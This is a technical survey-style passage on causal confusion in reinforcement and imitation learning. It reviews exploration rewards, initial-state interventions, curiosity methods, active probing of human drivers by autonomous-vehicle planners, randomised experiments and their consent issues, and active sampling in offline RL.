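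Exploration can't supply a missing input. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two states that produce the same observation but lead to different results. A model that receives only the current observation can't distinguish them, so its best prediction depends on how often the policy chooses each. The minimax prediction gives each result a probability of one half, which is correct only if the agent chooses both states equally often. Giving the model the agent's earlier choice as an input would solve the problem.

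### Three rewards and a world of keys and food

To send the agent to the revealing states, Volodin and colleagues tried three kinds of reward:

- **Edge reward.** To test a positive link from feature i to feature j, the agent earns fᵢ − fⱼ. It therefore looks for situations in which i is high and j is low.
- **Node reward.** The agent earns −|fᵢ − x| for bringing feature i close to a chosen value x, along with a term meant to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.
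- **Loss reward.** The agent earns the model's squared prediction error, added up over all the features.

The program trains an agent on one of these rewards, adds the agent's data to the earlier data, refits the model and designs the next reward. The model is linear and predicts each feature from the features one step earlier. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the remaining large weights become the arrows of the graph.

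The test environment was a grid world where the agent loses health at every step and has to eat to stay alive. It can also collect keys, which open chests for a reward, and press a button that only switches a lamp on and off. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it reaches the food. Noise sometimes makes food appear in empty cells, so seeing food doesn't reliably predict that health will rise. The model learned a false causal link from keys to improved health. To find this mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

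When items were placed at random in a small grid, taking random actions or acting to maximise the ordinary reward was enough to find the correct graph. In the other two layouts, both approaches almost never found it, while agents trained on the new rewards found it more often. On the fixed map, the loss reward worked best. The methods using the edge and node rewards worked quickly once they had selected the right link or feature to test, but they often selected the wrong one, and they stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew.

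These results show only that the idea can work on a small problem. The researchers designed the features by hand and included combinations such as "food and a key", so the true explanation was available to the model from the start. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 8,000 episodes on the fixed map and 50,000 on the larger one.

One version of the node reward penalized the agent if the averages and variances of the other features changed. The agent learned a new behaviour that produced the same statistics, so the penalty did not keep everything else fixed. Keeping part of the previous reward worked better.

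### Choosing where each demonstration starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that only requires choosing the state in which each demonstration begins. Starting states are drawn at random, and the expert performs the task as usual from each one. The method uses no reward and does not query the expert.

Later in a run, almost all the variables in a scene are correlated with one another because earlier states and actions affected them all. At the start, variables can be correlated only through how the scene was set up, and drawing the starting state at random removes that correlation.

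Their test keeps an input if at least one state variable, such as a position or speed, meets both of these conditions:

- the input in the first frame depends on the variable's starting value
- the expert's action during the first few steps also depends on it.

If no state variable meets both conditions, the program masks the input. It measures dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect any kind of relationship between two continuous variables, not just a linear one. The table below applies the test to the brake-light car, assuming the engineer places pedestrians and billboards independently.

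| Input | Depends on the starting state? | Does that part of the state affect the driver? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Yes, on the pedestrian's position | Yes | Keep |
| Dashboard light | No, nobody has braked yet | | Mask |
| Billboard | Yes, on the billboard's position | No | Mask |
| Pedestrian's shadow | Yes, on the pedestrian's position | Yes | Keep |

The last decision is wrong if the driver ignores shadows, because the test checks only whether the input and the driver's behaviour have a common source, not whether the input affects that behaviour. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the test never masks a true cause, so its only errors are failures to mask. They call it conservative for this reason. They also prove that, with a randomly chosen starting state, the test still finds every correct mask it would have found otherwise, and in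 some systems it finds more.

The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a known number of steps, and responds only to inputs that reflect the underlying state. It also assumes that the starting states cover every possibility. With a limited number of demonstrations, a weak but real dependence can fall below the threshold, and the test will then mask a true cause.

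Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and a square in the corner of the image changed colour with the expert's last action. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and the position of a red dot revealed the last two motor commands. Masking greatly improved on plain behaviour cloning in both. In CartPole it performed almost as well as a policy trained with the corner of the image covered by hand, but in Reacher a gap remained. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

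This approach suits signals like the dashboard light, which record past actions and have nothing to record at the start. It would not solve the copycat problem in which two successive frames reveal the car's motion, because speed is part of the starting state and affects what the driver does. It also needs measurements of the underlying state, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. Starting a real car at a random speed with a pedestrian at a random distance would be dangerous, so the demonstrations would need a simulator or dummies.

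### Why trial and error can stop too early

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that reinforcement learning agents can suffer from causal confusion even though they see what their own actions do. Whether they do depends heavily on the policy that collects the data. When that policy explores too little, many algorithms learn to rely on spurious correlations. Lyle and colleagues demonstrate that even a mild change in the environment can then cause a catastrophic failure.

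Some of the affected algorithms have PAC-MDP guarantees, which limit how long an algorithm will act noticeably worse than the best policy. These guarantees cover only performance in the training environment, so an agent that does well there can meet them without exploring further. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that always runs right would find no evidence in the training levels that it has learned the wrong goal.

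Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that uses interaction to test causal hypotheses. They report that it avoided causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

### Adding noise to a planner's actions

Adding noise is a simpler way to get more varied data. In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) trained forward models of a simulated robot hand that had 13 motors and 132 sensor readings and had to feel an object it could not see. They judged each model by how well a planner could use it to press the fingertips against something.

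They compared four ways of collecting data. Two used random movements, with noise that was either independent at each step or persisted from step to step. In the other two, a planner chose actions to maximise either fingertip pressure or the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Adding persistent noise to either planner's actions led to much better models, because the planners alone did not produce enough variety.

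Planners tend to take the same action in the same situation, so their data don't show what a different action would have done. Adding noise to the planner's actions provides that variation. Noise that persists from one step to the next also moves the hand further. Amos and colleagues' noise keeps about 80 per cent of its value from each step to the next, so over a long run its total push is about five times that of independent noise with the same random input at each step.

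However, noise produces actions close to the planned ones. It would almost never produce the ten specific actions in a row that the long route in Volodin's example requires. Noise suits a model that has the right inputs but has seen too few actions in each situation.

### Curiosity and noisy surroundings

Volodin's loss reward resembles curiosity, an older idea in which an agent is rewarded for reaching situations that its model predicts badly. A well-known weakness of curiosity is that some things stay unpredictable however much data the agent collects, so the agent may spend its time watching something like television static.

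*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares exploration methods in a simulated world where some cells are predictable and others are random. When an agent was rewarded for prediction error, its model stopped improving after 14,000 steps, with an error between 5.5 and 5.9. An agent that moved at random reached an error of 2.35 by step 35,000. A second early form of curiosity reached 2.94, which was also worse than random on average. The paper's own method, which rewards reductions in prediction error, needed over 21,000 fewer steps than that second form to bring the error below 3.

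Volodin's loss reward could have the same weakness, because it also rewards the agent for errors that no causal discovery could remove. Amos and colleagues rewarded their agent for maximising uncertainty, which depends on a similar condition, and they note that their simulated world was deterministic apart from the hidden object. In a noisy world, it makes more sense to reward the agent for resolving uncertainty about causes than for being surprised.

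### Exploring where the causal links are uncertain

In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for being in situations where it is uncertain about the causal graph. Their method sorts situations into groups and learns a separate graph for each one, because a single graph cannot describe well a case such as a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked. For every possible arrow, the method estimates the probability that the arrow exists, and the agent's reward is the total entropy of these estimates in its current situation.

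A causal link with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.29 bits. The agent therefore gains little reward from a link once it is confident that the link exists, even if the result remains noisy. As written, the formula depends only on the situation and not on which variable the agent changes next, so it can lead the agent to situations where a link is uncertain but can't guide its choice of what to test there.

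After each experiment, the method checks whether the observed value of variable j is more probable given that the agent set variable i. If so, the method raises the probability of an arrow from i to j, and otherwise it lowers that probability.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment where changing one object can change others, and where the graph depends on the objects' state. They measured prediction accuracy in unfamiliar states after corrupting the values of some objects. The table compares the full method with a reduced version of it and with FCDL, an earlier method that also learns several graphs but does not direct exploration. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

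| Graph and corrupted objects | Full method | FCDL | Without "intervention verification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2 ± 13.9% | 57.8 ± 9.9% | 48.3 ± 8.2% |
| Fork, 6 | 50.0 ± 8.6% | 47.7 ± 6.7% | 46.5 ± 3.7% |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0 ± 6.6% | 50.7 ± 10.1% | 50.4 ± 8.1% |
| Chain, 6 | 49.7 ± 5.1% | 48.1 ± 5.9% | 48.7 ± 4.4% |

The full method leads in every row, but most of the leads are small enough to be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the lead of 5.4 points over FCDL in the first row has a standard error of about 6. The evidence from a robot-arm task is somewhat better, with a reward of 3.19 ± 0.14 against 2.85 ± 0.47 for the best alternative. The contribution of exploration is hard to judge because the paper's text and table describe the two reduced versions differently. According to the text, one of them lacks the exploration reward, but neither is labelled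 that way in the table.

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two forward models. One uses every input, and the other uses only the inputs that the learned graph marks as causes. The agent earns a reward for actions on which their predictions differ. This resembles the disagreement score for expert questions, because the two models agree wherever the omitted inputs make no difference.

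One approach rewards the agent for empowerment, the amount of information its action carries about the next state. An agent with high empowerment spends its time on things it can affect. In a robot task, this would mean handling the movable objects and ignoring the fixed ones.

One experiment measured the effect of the exploration method by adding it to two existing methods of finding the causal graph and comparing each combination with the existing method alone, using four random seeds. On simple graphs there was little room for improvement. On the densest graph, the share of true arrows found rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with the first method and from 0.79 to 0.90 with the second. The share of reported arrows that were real barely changed with the first method (0.97 to 0.96) and rose with the second (0.92 to 0.97). The main benefit was therefore finding arrows that the existing methods had missed.

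A more accurate causal graph does not guarantee a better plan. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) studies this in agents built from language models. It compares a model built from ordinary observation, one built from the results of interventions, and one given the true causal structure. This design is useful because if an agent fails even with the true structure, the fault lies in how it uses the model rather than in the experiments.

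### Actions that move several variables at once

Experiments are easiest to interpret when the agent can change only one variable, but most actions change several at once. In the grid world, opening a chest uses up a key and gives a reward at the same moment. Braking slows a car, changes its distance from the car behind and turns on its brake lights.

Here too, an experiment must set one variable of a pair and leave the other alone, and Zhao and colleagues require at least one such intervention for every arrow. If an action always moves two variables together, repeating it will not show which of them affects the other.

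Actions that overlap only partly can still be enough if their effects add up. Suppose one action moves A and B and changes the outcome by 5, another moves B and C and changes it by 7, and a third moves A and C and changes it by 4. Then

A = (5 + 4 − 7) / 2 = 1

which leaves 4 for B and 3 for C. With only the first two actions, infinitely many answers would fit. The calculation also fails if the variables interact, for example if B matters only when A is high.

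Volodin and colleagues treat running a new policy as setting the features to particular values, but an agent's behaviour is not quite an intervention in the strict sense. An agent rewarded for high health gets it by eating, so its health still depends on food. A true do(health) would override that dependence. The new data are still useful because they contain feature combinations that the old data lacked, but an engineer should not analyse them as though the agent had set its health directly.

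### Cost and danger

The number of episodes matters much more on real hardware than in a simulator. Amos and colleagues took two days to record 1,140 grasping runs with a real robot hand, or 570 a day. At that rate, the tens of episodes that policy execution needed on Hopper would take a morning at most, GAIL's 1,500 episodes would take under three days, and the 50,000 episodes of Volodin's larger grid world would take almost three months.

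Some experiments are dangerous because of what they test. At the start of policy execution, half of all masks hide the pedestrian from the brake-light car, so half of the first runs use a policy that ignores pedestrians. Volodin's edge reward has a similar problem. To test whether keys improve health, it gives the agent more reward for holding keys while its health is low, which the agent can achieve by starving. The loss reward is higher for whatever the model predicts badly, which for a car could easily be a crash.

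A planner can screen out actions that its model predicts will be unsafe, as Madapathi's does. But the experiment is needed only because the engineer doesn't trust the model, and a causally confused model may be wrong about the actions it is meant to screen. Limits that don't depend on the model are safer. Amos and colleagues restricted the real hand's joints so that its fingers could not push against each other, and reduced the strength of its motors. They also limited how much their simulated planner could change each motor command from one step to the next.

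Such limits can put the revealing situation out of reach. Zhao and colleagues note that no sequence of interventions can reach some states, and that nobody has yet worked out how this affects the graphs their method learns. They also leave the question of how to spend a limited budget to future work. A reasonable rule for now is to divide each experiment's expected information gain by the time or other resources it uses. By that rule, a simulated test that provides 0.5 bits in a minute is better than a track test that provides 0.9 bits in an hour, as long as the simulator models the relevant causes correctly.

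That condition is easy to meet for a dashboard light, because the engineer knows how it is wired. It is much harder for other drivers, because a simulated driver reacts to the car only in ways that were programmed or learned from the same recordings.

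## Probing the people whose behaviour is predicted

When a move is missing from the recorded data, someone has to make it around people to learn how they respond. A planner can pick actions that reveal what kind of driver it is dealing with, which helps it handle the current encounter. Alternatively, it can choose at random between harmless actions and compare the responses, which shows whether its actions have any effect.

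### What recordings of people leave out

Drivers mostly pull out in front of cars that are already slowing, so recordings contain few merges in front of cars that aren't. Recordings of teamwork have the same gap. A cook normally checks that the other cook has a free hand before handing over a hot pan, so recordings rarely show what happens after a badly timed handover.

Longer recordings don't resolve causal confusion. The dataset behind *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* covers 18 years of continuous driving, but the drivers chose every manoeuvre in it. Much of any such dataset also contains little interaction. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) points out that two cars can be close together without affecting each other. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that giving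 a model one road user's recorded future changed its prediction for another much more in scenes selected for interaction than in standard ones. Selecting such scenes gives more reactions per hour of data, but the drivers still chose their moves after looking at each other.

### A merge the planner never tries

A robot car could instead collect data from its own encounters. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), tested whether that is enough. Their robot drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A human-driven car starts behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by moving left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. It loses time if it lets the human pass first.

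The simulated human driver was a program that planned five steps ahead, weighing progress against collisions, lane edges, leaving the road and harsh control. It also received the robot's plan, which real drivers don't have. The researchers compared two models of this driver. The theory-of-mind model assumes that the human maximises a reward built from those same considerations, and learns only how much each one matters. The black-box model, a neural network with three layers of 128 neurons, predicts the human's actions from both cars' histories and the robot's plan, without assuming any goals.

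Both models were first trained on data of the human driving alone, and at that point they made very similar predictions but led to different plans. The theory-of-mind model assumed that the human wants to avoid collisions, so even without interaction data it predicted that the human would slow down, and the robot merged in front. The black-box model had no data on how the human responds to another car, so its prediction hardly changed with the robot's plan, and the robot waited.

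Swamy and colleagues then gave the black-box model three kinds of interaction data, training it five times at each data size.

| Data | What the robot did while collecting it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Drove at constant speed near the human | No improvement |
| On-policy | Followed its own plans, with repeated retraining | No improvement |
| Idealised exploration | Also drove as the best plan for the true human would | Large improvement, with about ten times the data the theory-of-mind model needed |

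Swamy and colleagues write that idealised exploration brought the black-box model up to the theory-of-mind model's performance. They also write that the robot using the black-box model still let the human pass first on average, so the match was probably not exact. A method that learned to drive by trial and error, with no model of the human, needed several orders of magnitude more data and did worse.

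On-policy retraining fails here because the robot never tries the merge. This is surprising, since retraining on the robot's own encounters is the usual remedy for distribution shift. In the earlier example of a car edging into a gap, success was worth 10 and failure −50, so edging forward is worthwhile only if the other driver makes room more than 83 per cent of the time. Suppose drivers make room 95 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 50. The car therefore waits, and records only how people behave when it does. The estimate stays at 50 per cent however many encounters it records, and each time the car forgoes an expected gain of 7.

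Idealised exploration is impractical because it requires the true model of the human. The theory-of-mind model did not discover the human's reaction, because its designers had supplied it. Swamy and colleagues say that if this model had started without that reaction and seen none in its data, it would have become stuck in the same way.

### Wrong predictions that suited the planner

The researchers also changed the simulated human in eight ways that broke the theory-of-mind model's assumptions, for example by adding blind spots or making the human plan only one step ahead. The theory-of-mind model did better at first in every case they plotted. With enough data, the black-box model matched it in most of these cases but never did better.

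This was partly luck. One of the altered humans was aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot, but the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot. The planner looked only a few steps ahead, and over those steps merging in front was worse than waiting. The wrong prediction made merging look better, so the robot merged, and over the whole drive this earned more reward than waiting. With a more accurate model, the same planner would have waited and earned less.

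In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind a human and tried to make them move aside. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan because they had the human leaving the lane. Driving reward alone is therefore weak evidence that a model describes people correctly. A car that earns high reward is still dangerous on a real road if it cuts in because it overestimates how much an aggressive driver will brake.

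### Choosing actions that reveal the driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a robot car a reason to try informative moves. The car assumes that the driver has a hidden type φ, such as attentive or distracted, and keeps a probability b(φ) for each type. After each response it updates them:

b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(response | situation, robot's action, φ)

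The car then chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

H(b) − H(b′) + λ × r

where H is the entropy, r is the ordinary driving reward, including collision avoidance, and λ sets its weight. The first two terms are the expected information gain about the driver's type.

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that when the robot nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows down 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. With these made-up figures, the nudge provides an expected 0.40 bits of information about the driver's type. If the driver slows, the probability of "attentive" rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Staying in lane provides no information if both types respond to it in the same way.

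To predict drivers' responses, Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car used this model to generate three probes: nudging into the next lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into a junction.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a wheel and pedals. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone, and the robot car either probed them or only watched. Across both robot behaviours, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching for both groups. As the car learned that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less or backed out of the junction.

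The paper reports every difference between conditions as significant at p < 0.0001. The test statistics are in the thousands even though the study had eight people, so the analysis probably counted many moments from the same drive as separate observations, which would make the p-values too small. The direction of the result is still believable, because probing produced visibly larger differences between the two groups' driving.

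### A driver's type and an action's effect

This method infers a person's hidden state, or type, using a fixed model. The model specifies how each type responds to a nudge, and observations only change the probability of each type. The method doesn't test whether the nudge caused the response.

Suppose everyone slows at a certain spot because of a bend that the model leaves out. The robot nudges, the driver slows, and the robot infers that the driver is attentive. It may then pull out in front of someone looking at a phone. Probing more drivers there would repeat the mistake. To detect it, the engineer has to add "the nudge has no effect here" to the hypothesis set and compare drives at that spot with and without a nudge.

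The two problems also differ in how much time is available to solve them. A planner has a few seconds to learn a driver's type and must start again with the next driver. Whether nudges affect drivers at all is a question about drivers in general, so an engineer can answer it beforehand from many encounters and build the answer into the planner's model.

### Planners that probe while driving

The planners published in 2026 mostly address the first problem. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) tracks whether another driver is cooperative, neutral or aggressive, and chooses actions meant to reduce its uncertainty. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would increase it.) A second term steers the interaction towards a chosen outcome, and a limit on how bad the worst few per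 cent of predicted outcomes can be on average rules out risky probes. The planner succeeded in 96 per cent of 500 simulated merges, against 92 per cent for the best alternative, and took an average of 2.0 seconds per merge, compared with 4.7 or more for the alternatives.

The simulated humans in those tests responded deterministically, which makes probes unusually informative. Chakravarty and colleagues also report crashes in dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room for a useful probe. Combining probing with influence also makes drivers' responses harder to interpret. If the driver yields, the planner raises the probability that the driver is cooperative, even though the car may have forced the driver to yield. That hardly matters for the current merge, but records of such merges would be poor data on how cooperative drivers are.

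Other planners have no separate term for information. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that builds a tree of possible futures and updates its beliefs about the other drivers along each branch. A probe looks worthwhile if the benefit of better decisions later outweighs its immediate drawbacks. In one simulated ramp merge, the car accelerated at 0.8 seconds, saw the other driver yield, and then merged ahead without braking. At a roundabout, it drove another lap when the other driver would not let it out.

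These are single episodes in which the drivers follow the planner's own model, so they show that probing can emerge but not how often it helps. Even with a neural network fixing 76 per cent of the yes-or-no choices in advance, the planner also takes about 0.3 to 0.65 seconds to make a decision it needs every 0.2 seconds.

Mustafa and colleagues use a learned traffic model instead of a few driver types. A plan that provokes a clear reaction leaves less uncertainty about a collision, so the planner scores it as less risky. Their car completed 75 per cent of merges into an adjacent lane, against 62.5 per cent for the best alternative. It had no collisions in 20 on-ramp merges, while the alternatives collided in 10 to 25 per cent. The adjacent-lane figures are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so they appear to come from only 16 runs, which would make the lead 12 merges to 10. Twenty merges without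 a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate of one in ten.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, deal with when to stop probing. Their planner estimates a driver's trait with variance P and defines

clarity = 1 / (1 + P)

The planner pays a penalty of λ × (1 − clarity), averaged over the steps of its plan, so it has less reason to probe as it learns. It also demands an extra safety margin proportional to P. A short argument limits the cost of probing. Let J be the driving cost, A the average of 1 − clarity over the plan, U the plan that minimises J + λA, and V the plan that minimises J alone. Then

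J(U) + λA(U) ≤ J(V) + λA(V)

so J(U) − J(V) ≤ λ × [A(V) − A(U)]. The model never predicts a fall in clarity, which means that neither A can exceed the present value of 1 − clarity. Probing therefore adds at most λ × (1 − clarity) to the cost, apart from solver error. With P = 1 that limit is 0.5λ, and with P = 0.1 it is 0.09λ.

In 500 merges, the planner succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, against 92.6 per cent for the best alternative, and had six collisions (1.2 per cent) against seven (1.4 per cent). The comparison with reduced versions of the same planner, over two kinds of encounter, is more informative.

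| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes, with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

Probing without the adaptive margin led to four times as many collisions as a fixed margin. Adding the adaptive margin cut collisions by more than half, but the cautious version was still the safest.

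The adaptive margin depends on the model being right. In the kind of filter that Wang and colleagues use, the variance shrinks almost regardless of what the driver does, so clarity rises and the margin shrinks even if no real driver fits the model. Their analysis assumes that the variance reflects the true error, which an engineer would need to check on real drivers.

### Randomising a harmless action

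An engineer can learn whether an action has an effect by randomising when the car takes it. For example, to test whether signalling earlier makes drivers in the next lane more likely to make room, the engineer can have the car signal either five or three seconds before it starts to change lanes, chosen at random. Both timings are ordinary driving.

In recordings of human drivers, people tend to signal early when the other car is already slowing, because they have seen a gap opening. The slowing is therefore a confounder. The table uses made-up counts to compare 1,000 recorded encounters with 1,000 in which a coin toss determines whether the car signals early.

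| Other driver | Signal | Recorded | Made room | Coin toss | Made room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | Early | 400 | 360 | 250 | 225 |
| Already slowing | Late | 100 | 80 | 250 | 200 |
| Not slowing | Early | 100 | 30 | 250 | 75 |
| Not slowing | Late | 400 | 80 | 250 | 50 |

In the recordings, drivers made room after 78 per cent of early signals (390 of 500) and 32 per cent of late ones (160 of 500), a difference of 46 points. When the coin decides the timing, the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, a difference of 10 points. The separate rows show that this smaller difference is the true effect, since an early signal raises the rate from 80 to 90 per cent when the other driver is slowing and from 20 to 30 per cent when not.

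The two results differ because of who receives the early signals:

recorded: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

coin toss: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

In the recordings, 80 per cent of early signals went to drivers who were already slowing. The coin toss does not depend on what the other driver is doing, so that share falls to 50 per cent, the same as for late signals. An analyst whose data include the slowing could get the right answer from the recordings by comparing within rows. The coin toss gives the right answer even without data on slowing, and it also balances, on average, any other unrecorded factor, such as a wave of the hand.

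With 500 encounters in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 points either way, so the experiment would show that the effect is real. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 14 points, and the result could easily be due to chance.

The comparison stays fair only if the engineer keeps every encounter in the group assigned by the coin flip. Suppose the car cancels the lane change when the other driver speeds up, and the engineer drops those cases. An early signal gives the driver more time to speed up, so dropping them would remove more refusals from the early group and make early signals look better than they are. Encounters must also stay in their assigned group when a safety system overrides the coin flip.

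Experimenters can also set the size of a gap in traffic. In a simulator experiment, *Are you sure?* (2024) had people turn left across the path of an oncoming car that was 70 or 90 m away and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving. Because the researchers set the gap, the participants' caution could not influence it the way it does on the road. However, changing the distance while keeping the arrival time fixed also changes the car's speed. With 6.5 seconds to go, the nearer car travels at 39 km/h and the farther one at 50 km/h, so a difference in turning could come from the distance or from the speed.

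A real vehicle can randomise as part of its normal driving. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had a small self-driving car choose at random between fast and slow whenever it and a pedestrian were on course to meet. The probabilities came from a game-theoretic model and depended only on the current state, so an analyst could estimate the effect of going slow by comparing fast and slow choices made in the same state. Pooling all states would reintroduce confounding, because distance affects both the car's probabilities and the pedestrian's behaviour.

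### Keeping a way out

A probe has to be safe under every remaining explanation of the other driver's behaviour, including the one in which the driver does nothing. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) describes a planner that applies this rule when merging into gaps as small as half a car's length. The planner starts with a 0.5 chance of success for each driver and updates it according to whether that driver yields. It discards any move that would end in a collision if the driver didn't brake, even when braking is likely, so the car can always slow down and return to its lane. Isele notes that unpredicted responses can still be dangerous.

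Safe probes are mild, which limits what a model can learn from them. The off-policy data in Swamy's experiment showed the human responding slightly to a nearby car, and the black-box model could not predict from this how the human would respond to a car cutting in. A theory-of-mind model can extrapolate to stronger actions, but only by relying on assumptions that the mild data did not test.

### People who adapt, and people who differ

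Repeated probing can change the behaviour it measures. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's type stays fixed, but warn that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. Pedestrians who learn that a car always stops can step out in front of it every time, which is why Soni and Fox's car sometimes does not slow down. An effect measured with a handful of test cars may shrink once drivers have met thousands of them and learned that they back off. An engineer can check for such changes by continuing to randomise a small share of encounters after the main experiment.

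Safety measures can change behaviour too. In 540 crossings by 27 people, the operator of Soni and Fox's car made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The car moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to walk in small steps. In the best-fitting model, they valued avoiding a collision at only 3 seconds of their time, so we can probably infer little about faster traffic from these results.

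An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. The 10-point gain from early signals could mean that half of all drivers become 30 points more likely to make room and the other half 10 points less likely, perhaps because they speed up to close the gap. A single encounter shows a driver's response to only one of the two signals, so the engineer needs repeated encounters with the same drivers, or a recorded feature that distinguishes the two groups.

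People may differ more in their habits than in their reactions. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) varied the share of automated trucks in a driving simulator. Stable differences between drivers accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in average time gap that the experimental conditions left unexplained, but drivers did not differ significantly in how their gaps responded to the trucks (p = 0.083). Their responses may still have differed, because detecting such differences takes much more data than detecting an average response. Drivers also went faster and followed more closely as they got used to the simulator, so if an experiment always tests the same action last, the action's effect can't be separated from the effect of practice.

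### Consent

The pedestrians in Soni and Fox's study had signed consent forms and read that the car would sometimes try to pass in front of them. On a public road, nobody asks the drivers being probed for consent, though they carry part of the risk and may gain nothing from the result. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, but they expect some to react badly.

On public roads, it is reasonable to randomise only between actions that careful drivers already take and that the engineer has no reason to think differ in safety. Varying when the car signals could meet this standard. Nudging the car towards another driver to see whether they are paying attention does not, because the inattentive drivers it is meant to identify are the least able to avoid the car. Stronger probes belong in a simulator or on a closed track with volunteers, and some are too dangerous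 even there.

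## Using recorded data when no experiment is possible

When a probe would be too dangerous and no expert is available, the engineer has only the recordings. Sometimes these contain cases that refute the shortcut, like the 40 mismatched frames of the brake-light car, and the engineer only has to give those cases enough weight in training. If the recordings contain no such cases, or omit the real cause, the engineer has to rely on assumptions about how the data were generated.

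### Choosing which recorded steps to train on

*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) studies datasets in which the cases that could resolve causal confusion are present but rare. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never acts during training. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The program uses these steps to estimate Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Gupta and colleagues kept a standard learning algorithm and changed only which steps it trained on.

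Ordinary training draws steps uniformly. Gupta and colleagues gave each step a score and drew steps in proportion to their scores. One score is the prediction error, which measures how far Q(s, a) is from the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The other is disagreement within an ensemble of networks about the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is an average of the Q-values in that state, weighted towards the better actions. Suppose one network values "wait" and "go" at 1 and 3, and another values them at 11 and 13. Their Q-values differ by 10, but they agree on how much better it is to go, so their advantages are identical and the score is zero. The researchers tried this score for the recorded action and for the action that the program itself preferred.

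This method selects from old data and creates no interventions. It can still work because a few recorded steps already contradict the shortcut, though uniform sampling gives them almost no influence. If the engineer shows the brake-light network each of the 40 mismatched frames 24 times as often as each of the other 960, the two groups have equal weight in training, and the light rule is wrong on half the samples.

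The selection must also leave the relationship being learned unchanged. Choosing steps by their state and action does this, because the outcomes of a given action in a given state keep their usual proportions. Choosing by prediction error can favour steps whose outcomes were unusually lucky or unlucky. Gupta and colleagues note that some error on noisy steps may remain however long the model is trained, and they leave tests in noisier environments to future work.

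### A traffic light, a maze and a racing game

In Traffic-World, a simulated car follows others to a traffic light and must reach a goal beyond it. A tile in the corner of the image turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front is stopped or blocked. Obeying the tile is the best action in 98 per cent of the data points. With uniform sampling, the program needed four times as many training steps as it did without the tile. With sampling by score, it learned nearly as fast as it did without the tile, although results with the prediction-error score varied widely between random seeds.

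The researchers also checked whether disagreement picks out the right steps. In one rare type of step, the tile is yellow but the recorded car moves up a space because there is room. After one pass of uniform training, these steps ranked in the 98th percentile for disagreement.

The maze dataset has 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. On random goals, sampling by score matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the training steps, but the two methods had similar final results. Performance with the goal in the top-right corner levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, so an engineer who watched only that measure would have stopped training while the uniformly trained program was still confused about the goal.

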